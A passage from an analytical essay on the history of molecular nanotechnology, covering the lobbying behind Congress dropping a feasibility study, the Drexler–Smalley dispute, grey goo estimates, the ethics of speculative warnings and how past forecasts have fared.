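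Lovy then found someone willing to talk about it, Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field. As Lovy reported in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), Tinker said the alliance's leaders had complained about the study to Senator John McCain's staff. They argued that the government should concentrate on technologies with a market in the next 15 years or so. Tinker's account establishes that the alliance lobbied against the study, and makes lobbying the most likely reason for the change. It does not show who rewrote the clause, and the alliance later played down its part, according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance downplays role in MNT study deletion*.

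A journalist at *U.S. News* had a slightly different theory, that a clever drafter had replaced "replication" with "assembly". The texts don't support this. The House committee's bill mentions self-replicating machines in a separate clause about safety, and that clause survived almost intact. The final law therefore required reviewers to consider whether self-replicating machines needed guidelines, but no longer required them to find out whether anyone could build one. Congress was still willing to address speculative technologies, since the Act also directs the programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity".

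*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December, after both chambers had voted, so the exchange could not have led Congress to drop the study.

Tinker told Lovy that people were talking about $5 million for the study, and asked "what more would we know afterwards?" He expected a summary of Drexler's writings and of the Foresight Institute's conferences, "a lot of information about things that haven't been done". A literature review might well have turned out like that. But the House had also asked for the main barriers and a research agenda, and Jones's six challenges, which he wrote unpaid two years later, suggest that a competent panel could have produced both. The $5 million would have been less than 0.15% of what the Act authorised.

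### Modzelewski and the basement

The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, was less polite. According to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he told *U.S. News* that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Yet 405 members of the House had just voted for a bill that included the study, though few can have voted for it mainly for that reason. Modzelewski also admitted that everyone already knew self-assembly was possible, and said the study would look at "to what extent".

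Modzelewski later wrote an article about the "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits, panderers and other denizens of their mom's basements". He wrote that they had invented a fantasy in which "some devious cabal" had removed the study, although his own vice president had described the lobbying to a reporter. In an e-mail to Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee who sided with Drexler, he compared Reynolds's views to the delusions of a drunk who thinks bugs are crawling under his skin.

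*Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) collected many of these remarks along with the replies. Chris Phoenix wrote that nobody could dismiss two decades of research by name-calling, and that "self-assembly" sounded enough like the original wording to fool people. Peterson blamed "entrenched interests". Reynolds, trying to see the companies' side, suggested they might think the public should get used to harmless products before anyone discussed frightening ones, much as one would want to build the Wright brothers' aeroplane before worrying about nuclear missiles. He doubted that this would work, because attempts to shut down debate about other new technologies had failed.

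Modzelewski resigned in May 2004, but the study was not reinstated. Several people told The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs* that his remarks had annoyed the companies he represented and led to his removal.

Drexler's camp could also be harsh. On its page about the debate, the Foresight Institute described some chemists as "confused and threatened" because their careers depended on an old way of doing things, and called the idea of scientific evidence against the technology an "urban legend". In a commentary that the Foresight Institute reposted, Lovy relayed one source's view that the more the advocates attacked people who disagreed with them, the less those people wanted to include them.

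### The comparison with cryonics

Some years later, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took up the question of self-inflicted damage. He was studying how young fields grow, partly for lessons about research on the risks of advanced AI. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Only about 250 people had been frozen since the 1960s, and most scientists were very sceptical of the practice.

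He thinks both fields made the same two mistakes. Their advocates went to the public before doing much technical work, which annoyed scientists who saw an unproven idea getting more attention than their own. The advocates also disparaged the nearest established science, cryobiology in one case and chemistry in the other, where they might have found recruits and money. The established scientists then did boundary work to keep them out.

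The first part fits Drexler fairly well. He published a technical paper in 1981, but his popular book came out six years before his detailed technical one. The second part is harder to judge. The Foresight Institute's harshest remarks about chemists came after the 2003 exchange, when the NNI had already gone ahead without Drexler, so they may have been as much a reaction to exclusion as a cause of it.

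Drexler also faced much milder boundary work than cryonicists did. By a cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged a state board that regulated funeral directors to shut them down. Chemists mocked Drexler, and one critic called his movement a "nanoreligion". But he had a doctorate from MIT and testified at a Senate hearing, and the National Research Council invited him to speak.

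Clinton launched the NNI in 2000, but Muehlhauser writes that Bush created it in 2003 and that Drexler was largely excluded then. The Act Bush signed in 2003 gave the existing programme a basis in law. The error matters a little because the important decisions came earlier than Muehlhauser's date implies. Roco's group had planned the programme around research other than Drexler's before Smalley published his *Scientific American* article, and well before Smalley and Drexler exchanged letters. Their quarrel can't have been the original reason for Drexler's exclusion, though it may have kept him out afterwards.

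Muehlhauser is "very uncertain" whether these mistakes made much difference. He says that he looked into the two fields quickly, and that the weakness of their basic claims may entirely explain their slow growth. A field whose central idea is very hard to demonstrate will have little technical work to show, so its advocates will write for the public and irritate scientists. On that account, the irritation and the slow growth have the same cause.

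His other case studies are further evidence that publicity and rudeness do not always ruin a young field. The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass audience through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, and the free-market movement he led went on to great success. Economists who moved into American law schools told family lawyers that practically everything they believed was wrong, yet their approach became mainstream within a few decades. Both movements had rich backers, and the law-school economists could also produce publishable results almost at once. Publicity and rudeness are probably more dangerous for a field with few results and little money, but these cases don't settle how much exclusion contributed to the lack of progress since then.

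### When is a motive evidence?

Each side accused the other of endangering support for research. Smalley thought frightening stories would turn the public against nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute said that false arguments like his were "thwarting students and crippling research", and Drexler later complained that young researchers kept hearing that molecular manufacturing would damage their careers. Both complaints could be true, but neither is evidence about whether an assembler would work.

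Claims about how public argument affects a field can be checked against its funding. Joy's article appeared in April 2000, and McCray found no direct evidence that it influenced Congress that summer. The NNI's budget then rose every year. So the fears that worried Smalley had not cost the field much money when he warned about them, although he could have replied that they still might. The Foresight Institute had a stronger case, because by its count the NNI had given nothing directly to molecular manufacturing, but this doesn't show that Smalley was the reason.

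The institute also explained away Smalley's objections by pointing to his motives. It said Joy's article made him afraid for the NNI, which funded his research, and that he therefore declared assemblers impossible. But Smalley was already talking about fat and sticky fingers in 1997, three years before Joy's article, so the objection can't have come from fear for the budget, though that fear might explain why he became so loud.

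Even if the story were true, how much it should change anyone's mind would depend on whether they were relying on Smalley's word or on his argument.

A Nobel laureate's interests matter a lot to someone who can't follow the chemistry and simply trusts him. Suppose this person thinks there is a 50% chance that assemblers are feasible. A disinterested expert might call them impossible 90% of the time if they are impossible and 10% of the time if they are feasible, so hearing this expert call them impossible lowers the person's estimate to 10%. An expert with a budget to protect might call them impossible 90% of the time if they are impossible and 60% of the time if they are feasible, so the same claim from this expert lowers the estimate only to 40%. If an expert would call them impossible either way, the estimate stays at 50%.

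But discovering that a critic of Drexler has a motive can't normally push the estimate that assemblers are feasible above 50%, because bias is a reason to ignore the critic and doesn't support Drexler's claims. The estimate would rise above 50% only if the critic were *more* likely to say "never" when assemblers are feasible, for example because he secretly believes in them and wants to hide the danger. The Foresight Institute did not accuse Smalley of this. It suggested that he had not read the literature.

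Motive matters much less when people can examine the argument itself. Smalley's claim that every nearby atom needs its own finger is wrong, and his point about the short list of reliable reactions is good, whether or not he had grants to protect. Merkle had spent years promoting the technology, but another chemist can repeat his calculation of how a tool might place a carbon atom. His interest is a reason to have someone repeat it, and to ask whether he tried other reactions that failed and went unpublished, because readers can't see those choices in the finished paper.

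Motives are also easy to invent. Smalley had a reason to deny that assemblers were possible, because they frightened people, but he also had a reason to go along with the idea, because the promise of a revolution helped to sell the programme. Drexler's reputation and the Foresight Institute's reason to exist both depended on the machines being feasible. When everyone in an argument has an interest, pointing out only one side's interest amounts to choosing a side. People often make the same accusations in arguments about AI.

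Looking for people who speak against their own interest is more useful. Once Moriarty had his grant for mechanosynthesis, talking up where the work might lead would have been an easy way to get another, but he kept doubting the larger claims in public. His doubt deserves more weight than the same doubt from someone competing with him for money.

Sometimes the dispute is about motive. Lovy wrote in *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* that he was not qualified to judge the science, but had covered enough government to question why officials preferred Smalley's view. He thought they had chosen it because it was convenient, without carefully studying the merits. He had good evidence for this in the case of the change to the 2003 bill, because an official of the trade group told him what the group had asked for and why. That evidence helps explain how Congress came to drop a question that was still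 open.

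## Was it right to warn about grey goo before anyone knew it was possible?

Companies and officials had a particular reason to keep their distance from Drexler, who had described in *Engines of Creation* how self-copying machines might escape and consume every living thing on Earth. Freitas and Merkle trace the concern about self-copying machines back to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. But Drexler tied it to a technology he expected people to build, and he put the name "gray goo" into print.

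### Sixty-eight billion machines in ten hours

Drexler's arithmetic begins with one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. He gave it a billion atoms, several times as many as he thought it needed, and assumed that it could place a million atoms a second. It would therefore copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. In the passage, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, he points out that one machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After t seconds, the number of machines is

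N = 2^(t/1000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion.

Those 68.7 billion machines would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, less than a mosquito, but after another 70 doublings, or about 19 hours, they would weigh as much as all the carbon in living things. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but added that the bottle would have run dry long before then.

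Drexler knew he was describing growth without limits. His calculation also applies to bacteria, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler thought replicators might escape such limits, and wrote that tough, omnivorous ones could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". His calculation doesn't support that figure, because it assumes a bottle of ready-made ingredients, which a forest doesn't provide.

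### What would slow the machines down?

Fourteen years later, Freitas (2000) published the first systematic estimate of how fast such machines could consume the living world, a process he called "ecophagy", in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, found Freitas's title needlessly obscure but thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

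Freitas assumed a smaller and faster machine than Drexler's, with about 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. The time it would need depends on which limit applies:

| Limit | Time to consume the living world |
|---|---|
| Copying speed alone | About 2 hours |
| Wind, from a single starting point | About a month |
| Waste heat, if the Earth warms by no more than 4°C | About 20 months |

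The wind matters because replicators that stay where they started soon eat everything within reach. After that, only those at the edge of the patch can feed, and growth is no longer exponential. Freitas assumed an average wind speed of 10 metres a second and ignored the jet streams, which are several times faster. An attacker could remove this limit by releasing replicators at thousands of sites, but a laboratory accident starts in one place.

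Self-replicating machines would get more energy from eating plants than from sunlight, because living matter on land holds about ten times as much usable energy per square metre as the sun delivers there in an eight-hour day. But the machines would also need particular elements. The designs available in 2000 used much more sulphur than living things contain, and Freitas calculated that collecting it could slow the copying by a factor of up to 41. The diamond the machines would make from plants also stores more energy than the plants themselves, so they might run out of fuel before they had used all the carbon, though the plants would still be destroyed.

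The doubling formula also leaves out faulty copies. If only half the copies work, the population grows by half every 1,000 seconds instead of doubling, and after ten hours there are about 2 million machines instead of 68 billion. That delays the disaster without preventing it. Growth stops only if the average machine wears out before it has made one working copy. An arm that misplaces one atom in a million would leave about a thousand mistakes in a machine of a billion atoms, so the share of copies that work would depend on how many mistakes a machine could tolerate.

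Freitas focused mainly on the heat that replicators would give off. He used Drexler's estimate that building with carbon would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more into space. At that rate, the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months, to escape. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, and Freitas expected satellites to detect the warming.

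Physics allows a shorter time than Freitas's 20 months. On the same assumptions, replicators that kept going until water boiled could finish their last doubling in about two weeks. Freitas also used a high estimate of the heat. Drexler's figure was for each kilogram of finished product, but Freitas applied it to every kilogram of living matter, less than a quarter of which is carbon. Counting only the finished machines shortens the 20 months to between four and five. Freitas also assumed that little of the heat would reach the oceans. If the heat from burning every living thing were spread evenly through the oceans and the land beneath us, they would warm by only about a hundredth of a degree.

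The 20-month estimate could therefore easily be several times too long or too short. Still, weeks or months, unlike two hours, would give people time to respond if they had the means. The defences Freitas proposed were themselves advanced molecular machines.

He also thought an accident "highly unlikely". A machine that can digest every kind of living tissue, find its own food and survive outdoors is much harder to build than one that floats in a bottle, and he expected building one to take long, deliberate effort. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying hardware that forages for itself, though he exempted computer simulations. He wanted a research programme on defences, and satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots.

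### From a magazine article to a novel

Freitas was responding in part to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* had just appeared in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A self-copying machine could multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once, and a small group might be able to build such a machine from knowledge alone, without the rare materials a bomb requires. He proposed that people "relinquish" the most dangerous lines of research.

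Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's article introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until people had dealt with the safety issues.

Freitas and Merkle thought that giving up the technology would make the world more dangerous. They expected that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. Joy replied to Freitas that such defences would themselves be too dangerous to use. But Freitas had himself called for a moratorium, so the disagreement was partly about how much to ban. A rule against machines that forage outdoors would have stopped almost nobody's work, whereas Slate's *It's Impossible To Predict* notes that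 a ban on "nanotechnology" would have covered virtually all electronics, since chips already had parts smaller than 100 nanometres.

Michael Crichton published the novel *Prey* in 2002. University of Toronto Magazine describes its villains as swarms of tiny, flying robots that evolve and infect people. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, a law review article, cites a sceptical review of the book by Dyson, who pointed out that air resists very small fliers so strongly that a nanoscale robot could hardly chase a snail. This is a good objection to the plot of *Prey*, but a weaker one to grey goo, which would only have to drift.

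In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. The following year he wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the term and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet. Headline writers had introduced the term when he tried to raise other concerns about nanotechnology.

### Drexler tries to take it back

By then Drexler, too, wanted to be rid of the phrase. "Researchers resent it and I want to clean up the mess," he told a journalist in 2004, in remarks King, Whitaker and Jones reproduce in *Speculative Ethics*. That summer he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*.

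Phoenix and Drexler separated exponential growth from free-living replicators, which *Engines of Creation* had combined. Nanofactories could still multiply, but the machines inside them would run on prepared chemicals and could not feed on leaves or evolve. Someone would have to design a runaway replicator on purpose and add abilities that no manufacturer needs. They therefore proposed prohibiting such devices.

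They worried more about weapons. Weapons would be easier to design than an omnivorous replicator, a nanofactory could make them quickly and cheaply, and governments would have obvious reasons to pay for them. They concluded that people should treat the dangers mainly as a matter of military competition and arms control.

I find no fault in the argument about accidents if the factories work as described.

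Phoenix and Drexler showed only that nobody needs to build a runaway replicator. They granted that someone could build one, though with great difficulty and little incentive. But people do build harmful things that nobody needs, such as computer viruses. Phoenix and Drexler's proposal therefore depends on an effective prohibition, or on runaway replicators remaining very difficult to build.

It also came late, twelve years after *Nanosystems*, and a paper in a specialist journal was unlikely to reach Joy's readers or Crichton's.

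### How one scenario came to stand for the whole proposal

Grey goo was probably the least likely part of what Drexler described. It requires everything a nanofactory requires, plus a machine that can consume anything, survive outdoors, spread, and overcome whatever people use against it. Each extra condition can only lower the probability. But the story is easy to retell without any chemistry, while a nanofactory takes several pages to explain and sounds like little more than a better printer.

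The scenario was also useful to people with very different views. Campaigners could use it to get attention and novelists as a plot. Scientists who disliked Drexler's ideas could refute the wildest one and leave the impression that they had refuted the rest.

The danger of grey goo became a reason to deny that the machines were possible. Someone who wants to calm the public can say that nobody can build an assembler, or that a factory has no use for free-roaming replicators and governments can ban them. Anyone who gives the second answer concedes that Drexler may be right about the factory and has to ask people to trust a ban. Smalley, who accused Drexler of scaring children, gave the first answer, which is shorter and ends the discussion.

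The reasoning behind it is roughly that if assemblers are possible, grey goo will follow, but grey goo is absurd, so assemblers are impossible. The conclusion follows, but both premises are doubtful. Assemblers in a sealed factory need not lead to grey goo, and an outcome that sounds frightening or absurd can still happen. Drexler had helped make the first premise look plausible by introducing the technology and the catastrophe in the same book.

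### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

While scientists argued about whether the machines were possible, philosophers argued about whether anyone should be discussing their ethics. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, made the best-known case against it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt in Germany, was writing mainly about technologies that might enhance human beings, but he used molecular manufacturing as one of his examples. His argument has four steps:

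1. A writer begins with a conditional, such as "if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years".
2. The writer ends with a demand on the present, such as "we need to prepare for an age of global abundance". The "if" has disappeared along the way.
3. People have only so much ethical concern to spend.
4. Concern they spend on incredible futures is therefore lost to real problems, such as the toxicity of nanoparticles or the effects of electrodes that doctors already implant in patients' brains.

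The second step describes a real habit. Drexler wrote that the grey goo threat "makes one thing perfectly clear", that we must avoid certain accidents with replicating assemblers, when nobody knew whether such assemblers were possible. Nordmann also complains that people treat whatever physics permits as something engineers will be able to build. In a talk that Jones reported in *Against nanoethics*, on Soft Machines, Nordmann said he would be "overtaxed" as a citizen if he had to prepare for everything that doesn't break a few laws of nature.

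But an uncertain future can justify acting now. Homeowners buy fire insurance before they know whether there will be a fire, because they can't buy it afterwards. Anyone who calls for action also needs the premise that the event is likely enough to matter and that waiting would make preparation harder. Nordmann is right that people often leave this out. That is a reason to ask them for it, and some may have a good answer.

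Nordmann contrasts these scenarios with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He suggests judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by whether someone is currently funding research based on it. This test would have been circular for molecular manufacturing, which lacked funding partly because panels did not take it seriously.

Some of Nordmann's examples have also held up better than others. He mocked the minutes of a workshop on brain implants that let paralysed people spell out words. According to the minutes, the speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006 and might approach natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported in *Nature* that their implants turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, or nearly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic but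 not fanciful. Nordmann also said that reading such signals is a long way from reading thoughts, and he still has a point, since these implants detect the brain's attempts to move the muscles used in speech.

Nordmann's criticism holds up less well for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well prove false. Nordmann took this as an attempt to shift the burden of proof, as if anything we can't rule out deserved to be taken seriously. Bostrom's warning looks much better now than it did in 2007. But one good forecast doesn't justify every speculation, and molecular manufacturing was on the same list.

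### Roache's reply, and a sum

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the whole issue of speculation was a red herring. She thought ethicists should concentrate on whatever will do most to protect and promote what is valuable. How much attention a scenario deserves then depends on its stakes as well as its likelihood, and an unlikely event can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. She also argued that if ethicists waited for technologies to arrive, they would leave scientists without guidance while the important choices were being made.

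A small example shows how this works. A research council has money for one project. It can study nanoparticles, which it expects to save 100 lives, or runaway replicators. Say there is one chance in a million that replicators will someday kill all 8 billion people, and that the study would reduce this chance by 1%. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 80

The two projects save nearly the same number of expected lives, even though the replicators will almost certainly never exist. If the chance is one in 100,000, the replicator study saves 800 expected lives, far more than the other project.

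The obvious objection is that the probability is made up. Nobody can tell whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in a billion for a machine that nobody has built, and using the lower figure cuts the study's expected benefit ten-thousandfold, to 0.08 of a life. The 1% is also a guess, and it might even have the wrong sign. If Freitas and Merkle are right that alarm leads to bans and that bans delay defences, drawing attention to replicators could increase the danger.

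This problem gets harder when the stakes are higher. If we count all the people who might live in future, say 10¹⁶, even a one-in-a-billion chance gives the replicator study an expected value of 100,000 lives. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, observes that on this reasoning, existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, seem to give us grounds for abandoning every other project. Each such risk seems to do so separately, and we can't give everything to all of them.

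Such calculations are still useful because we can use them to work out how likely the disaster must be for the replicator study to be the better choice. In this example, the threshold is a little over one in a million. People can then argue about whether there is any reason to put the chance above that, rather than whether speculation is respectable.

The guessed probability also matters much less for precautions with small drawbacks. A rule against building replicators that forage outdoors would cost manufacturers almost nothing. If its drawbacks were equivalent to the loss of one life and it halved the risk, it would be worth having at any probability above one in four billion. A moratorium on all nanotechnology would mean giving up new medicines and materials, so its supporters would need a much higher probability, and better evidence for it.

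By this standard Drexler was right to warn. In 1986 he had a physical argument that such machines might be possible, nobody had refuted it, and the precaution he most needed was easy to take. The Foresight Institute later included it in a set of safety guidelines. But he was wrong to say, without a calculation to support it, that replicators might destroy the biosphere in days. And once he had a design that avoided the danger, he should have described it to the public as vividly as he had described the goo.

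### Does one worry crowd out another?

Both philosophers were partly arguing about a matter of fact, whether attention to remote dangers reduces attention to present ones. Nordmann assumes in his third and fourth steps that it does. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, likewise warns that unrealistic scenarios can do harm if they divert attention from more urgent issues. King and colleagues think grey goo probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to the toxicity of nanomaterials.

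None of them measured this. King and colleagues also report that some environmental groups apparently used the fear of grey goo to win support for their present concerns about companies profiting from technology. If so, the scare had the opposite effect for those groups, drawing attention to their concerns.

The philosopher Armin Grunwald quotes a European research project that turned the complaint into a slogan, "Move away from speculative debate!" He takes a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. He would keep the discussion of distant possibilities but call it exploratory philosophy, so that nobody mistakes it for advice on decisions due now. That seems sensible for philosophers, but news headlines are unlikely to preserve the distinction.

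Researchers have since tested the claim about distraction in the debate over AI, where critics often say that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities.

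Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines and then asked how worried they were about various risks. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some were about its immediate effects on society, and others were about its benefits. The researchers assigned the headlines at random, so differences between the groups' answers should be due to what they had read. If the critics were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias and misinformation.

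People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but their worry about immediate harms stayed high. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich's press office that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the result as support for a stronger view, that one worry about AI tends to go along with others. That may be true, but the experiments don't establish it. If the two worries were complements, reading about catastrophe should have made people *more* concerned about bias. The experiments found no decrease, which is what we would expect if the worries were independent.

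Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which messages move people and tested some on 1,063 respondents. They found that concern about AI rises more when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and they argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. All three problems apply to grey goo, yet it became famous. Evidently a scenario can spread widely through newspapers and novels without getting many people to act.

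We can learn little about legislators or funders from these experiments. A person can worry about two things at once and report both on a questionnaire without giving anything up, but a committee that spends an hour on one subject has an hour less for the others, and money granted to one project can't go to another. The experiments also measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. To test the claim about legislators, researchers would need to compare hearings, staff time and budgets before and after a scare.

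The history of nanotechnology offers a rough version of that test, though without a control group. American spending on nanoscale research kept rising after Joy's article. The Royal Society's 2004 report gave far more space to subjects such as nanoparticle safety than to molecular manufacturing, even though the public had heard a lot about grey goo. In neither case do officials seem to have neglected present problems because of a distant one. Molecular manufacturing itself did lose their attention, including the weapons that Phoenix and Drexler thought more dangerous than the goo.

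## What became of the predictions?

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and officials who ignored molecular manufacturing have so far suffered no consequences. Some forecasts have proved wrong, but others have not, because the people closest to the subject often attached conditions to their dates or declined to give any.

In *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book for general readers, Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit declined to predict when molecular nanotechnology would arrive. They wrote "No one knows", according to Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026). Smalley was equally cautious in 1997, when he told the Los Angeles Times that there was "no sensible way of telling right now". He added that success would seem far away "until some morning you wake up and there it is in the newspaper".

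Others were bolder. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. He was more specific two years later in *The Singularity Is Near*. Jones reports in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* that Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI in 2029. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who co-founded the design-software company Nanorex, made a similar forecast in his 2018 book *Where Is My Flying Car?*. In extracts that Sivers copied out under the same title, Hall expects that within a decade or two people will begin making machines that can make "absolutely anything".

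The table adds the forecasts that GiveWell collected.

| Forecaster | Forecast and conditions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, by 2004 | A fabricator is plausible within a decade | None by 2014, or since |
| Jones, 2004 | No synthetic life form that outdoes natural life for at least twenty years | Correct |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Wrong |
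| Phoenix, 2014 | As little as ten years, if governments run a secret crash programme | No known programme |
| Marblestone, 2014 | Dangers from molecular manufacturing extremely unlikely within ten years | Correct |
| Moriarty, 2014 | On an optimistic view, small solid objects built atom by atom in about thirty years, and nothing more advanced before then | Due in 2044 |
| Drexler, 2014 | Hard to rule out within ten years of starting a well-funded, well-focused programme, if enough people agree on the route; otherwise not for a long time | Conditions not met |
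| Hall, 2018 | Machines that can begin to make anything, within a decade or two | Due between 2028 and 2038 |

The sceptics' predictions have been more accurate, but they were also easier to get right. Most inventions don't arrive in any given decade, so someone who predicts each decade that an invention won't arrive will be wrong only about the decade in which it does.

Drexler's forecast has the opposite weakness of being almost impossible to prove wrong. The ten years start only if someone funds the programme, and a funded programme could fail without contradicting him, because he said only that success was "hard to rule out". His prediction of what would happen without such a programme was more definite, and it has been right so far.

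Phoenix's ten years is a different kind of claim because he was describing how a government might develop the technology secretly, by hiring competent scientists who were not famous enough to be missed. Drexler and Marblestone both thought a secret project implausible at the time. Marblestone expected gaps in chemical shipments and researchers' time to reveal it, and thought secrecy would also cut it off from lucky discoveries elsewhere.

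The extract gives Hall's forecast without conditions, but *Nanotechnology’s spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) says he meant a decade or two "with the proper urgency". If 2038 passes without such machines, that condition will allow his supporters to blame a lack of urgency.

### A survey that nobody can score yet

In July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal survey about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

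| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Survey respondents rated nanotech weapons and AI as equally likely to cause extinction, and more likely than any other cause, including all wars combined, which they put at 4%. Like Phoenix and Drexler, they worried more about nanotech weapons than nanotech accidents.

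The first figure implies a forecast about the technology itself, because weapons must be built before they can kill a million people. Anyone who answered 25% must have thought the chance of someone building them by 2100 was at least that high. That is a strong claim about machines that nobody had an agreed way to build.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros could have lowered the medians. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risks are also more likely than most to take such risks seriously.

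The peace since 2008 is almost no evidence against the survey. Suppose the 25% was right and the risk was the same every year until 2100. The chance of such an attack in the first 18 of those 92 years would be

1 − 0.75^(18/92) ≈ 5.5%

So even if the respondents were right, we should have expected nothing to happen by now. If they thought the danger would come mainly after 2050, the chance of an early attack was lower still.

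### DNA, motors and designed proteins

Several of the parts in Drexler's plan now exist, mostly as soft structures that work in water. They are easier to judge by how well they do a particular job, such as holding a part in place or moving it.

The late chemist Ned Seeman founded the field of DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA as a building material. Strands of DNA stick together where their chemical letters match. In *DNA origami*, a designer chooses letters that make a long strand fold into a planned shape. Enormous numbers of copies can fold at once in a test tube, because heat moves the strands around until matching letters meet. The resulting frameworks are cheap and have features a few nanometres across. But building with DNA limits engineers to a narrow range of materials, and DNA is too floppy to hold a small molecule within a tenth of a nanometre of its target.

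Drexler would like to use such materials for a molecular 3D printer. He told GiveWell that motors controlled by external light signals would move the printer's head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would stick to them. Marblestone and others have also supported work on a printer made from DNA. In 2022 it was still a proposal. If built, it would be the first machine on this route to resemble a factory tool.

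Chemists have also made moving parts, and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on synthetic molecular motors. But a motor is of little use alone. Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised* points out that an engineer can bolt a new full-sized motor into a machine the same day, whereas nobody has the everyday tools to make nanoscale devices in quantity and assemble them into systems. A factory would probably also need machinery at every size in between. The article compares the motor that won a prize from Feynman in 1960, which had a radius of 195 micrometres, with one in *Nanosystems* that has a radius of 195 nanometres. Shrinking by that factor of a thousand would take five rounds of Feynman's scheme, in which each set of mechanical hands makes another set a quarter of its size.

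Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, has made the most progress. Researchers now use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature, and living cells can manufacture them. According to Works in Progress, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, roughly 300 times as fast as a tabletop synthesiser, which takes two and a half minutes to add one.

Drexler's second step, protein machines that build with harder materials, is still missing. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who had once been eager to help develop Drexler's technology, wrote in *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024) that the tools for building with proteins and DNA mostly worked, but that there was not even a clear path to the tools for diamond-like designs. The post was about a program Drexler had launched that autumn for designing diamond-like parts. Drexler hoped volunteers would use it to build a library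 of components, and eventually a factory design complete enough that critics would have to argue about how well it worked. Such a design could answer Jones's complaint about black boxes, but it would not make the parts easier to build.

### Placing carbon atoms in Ottawa

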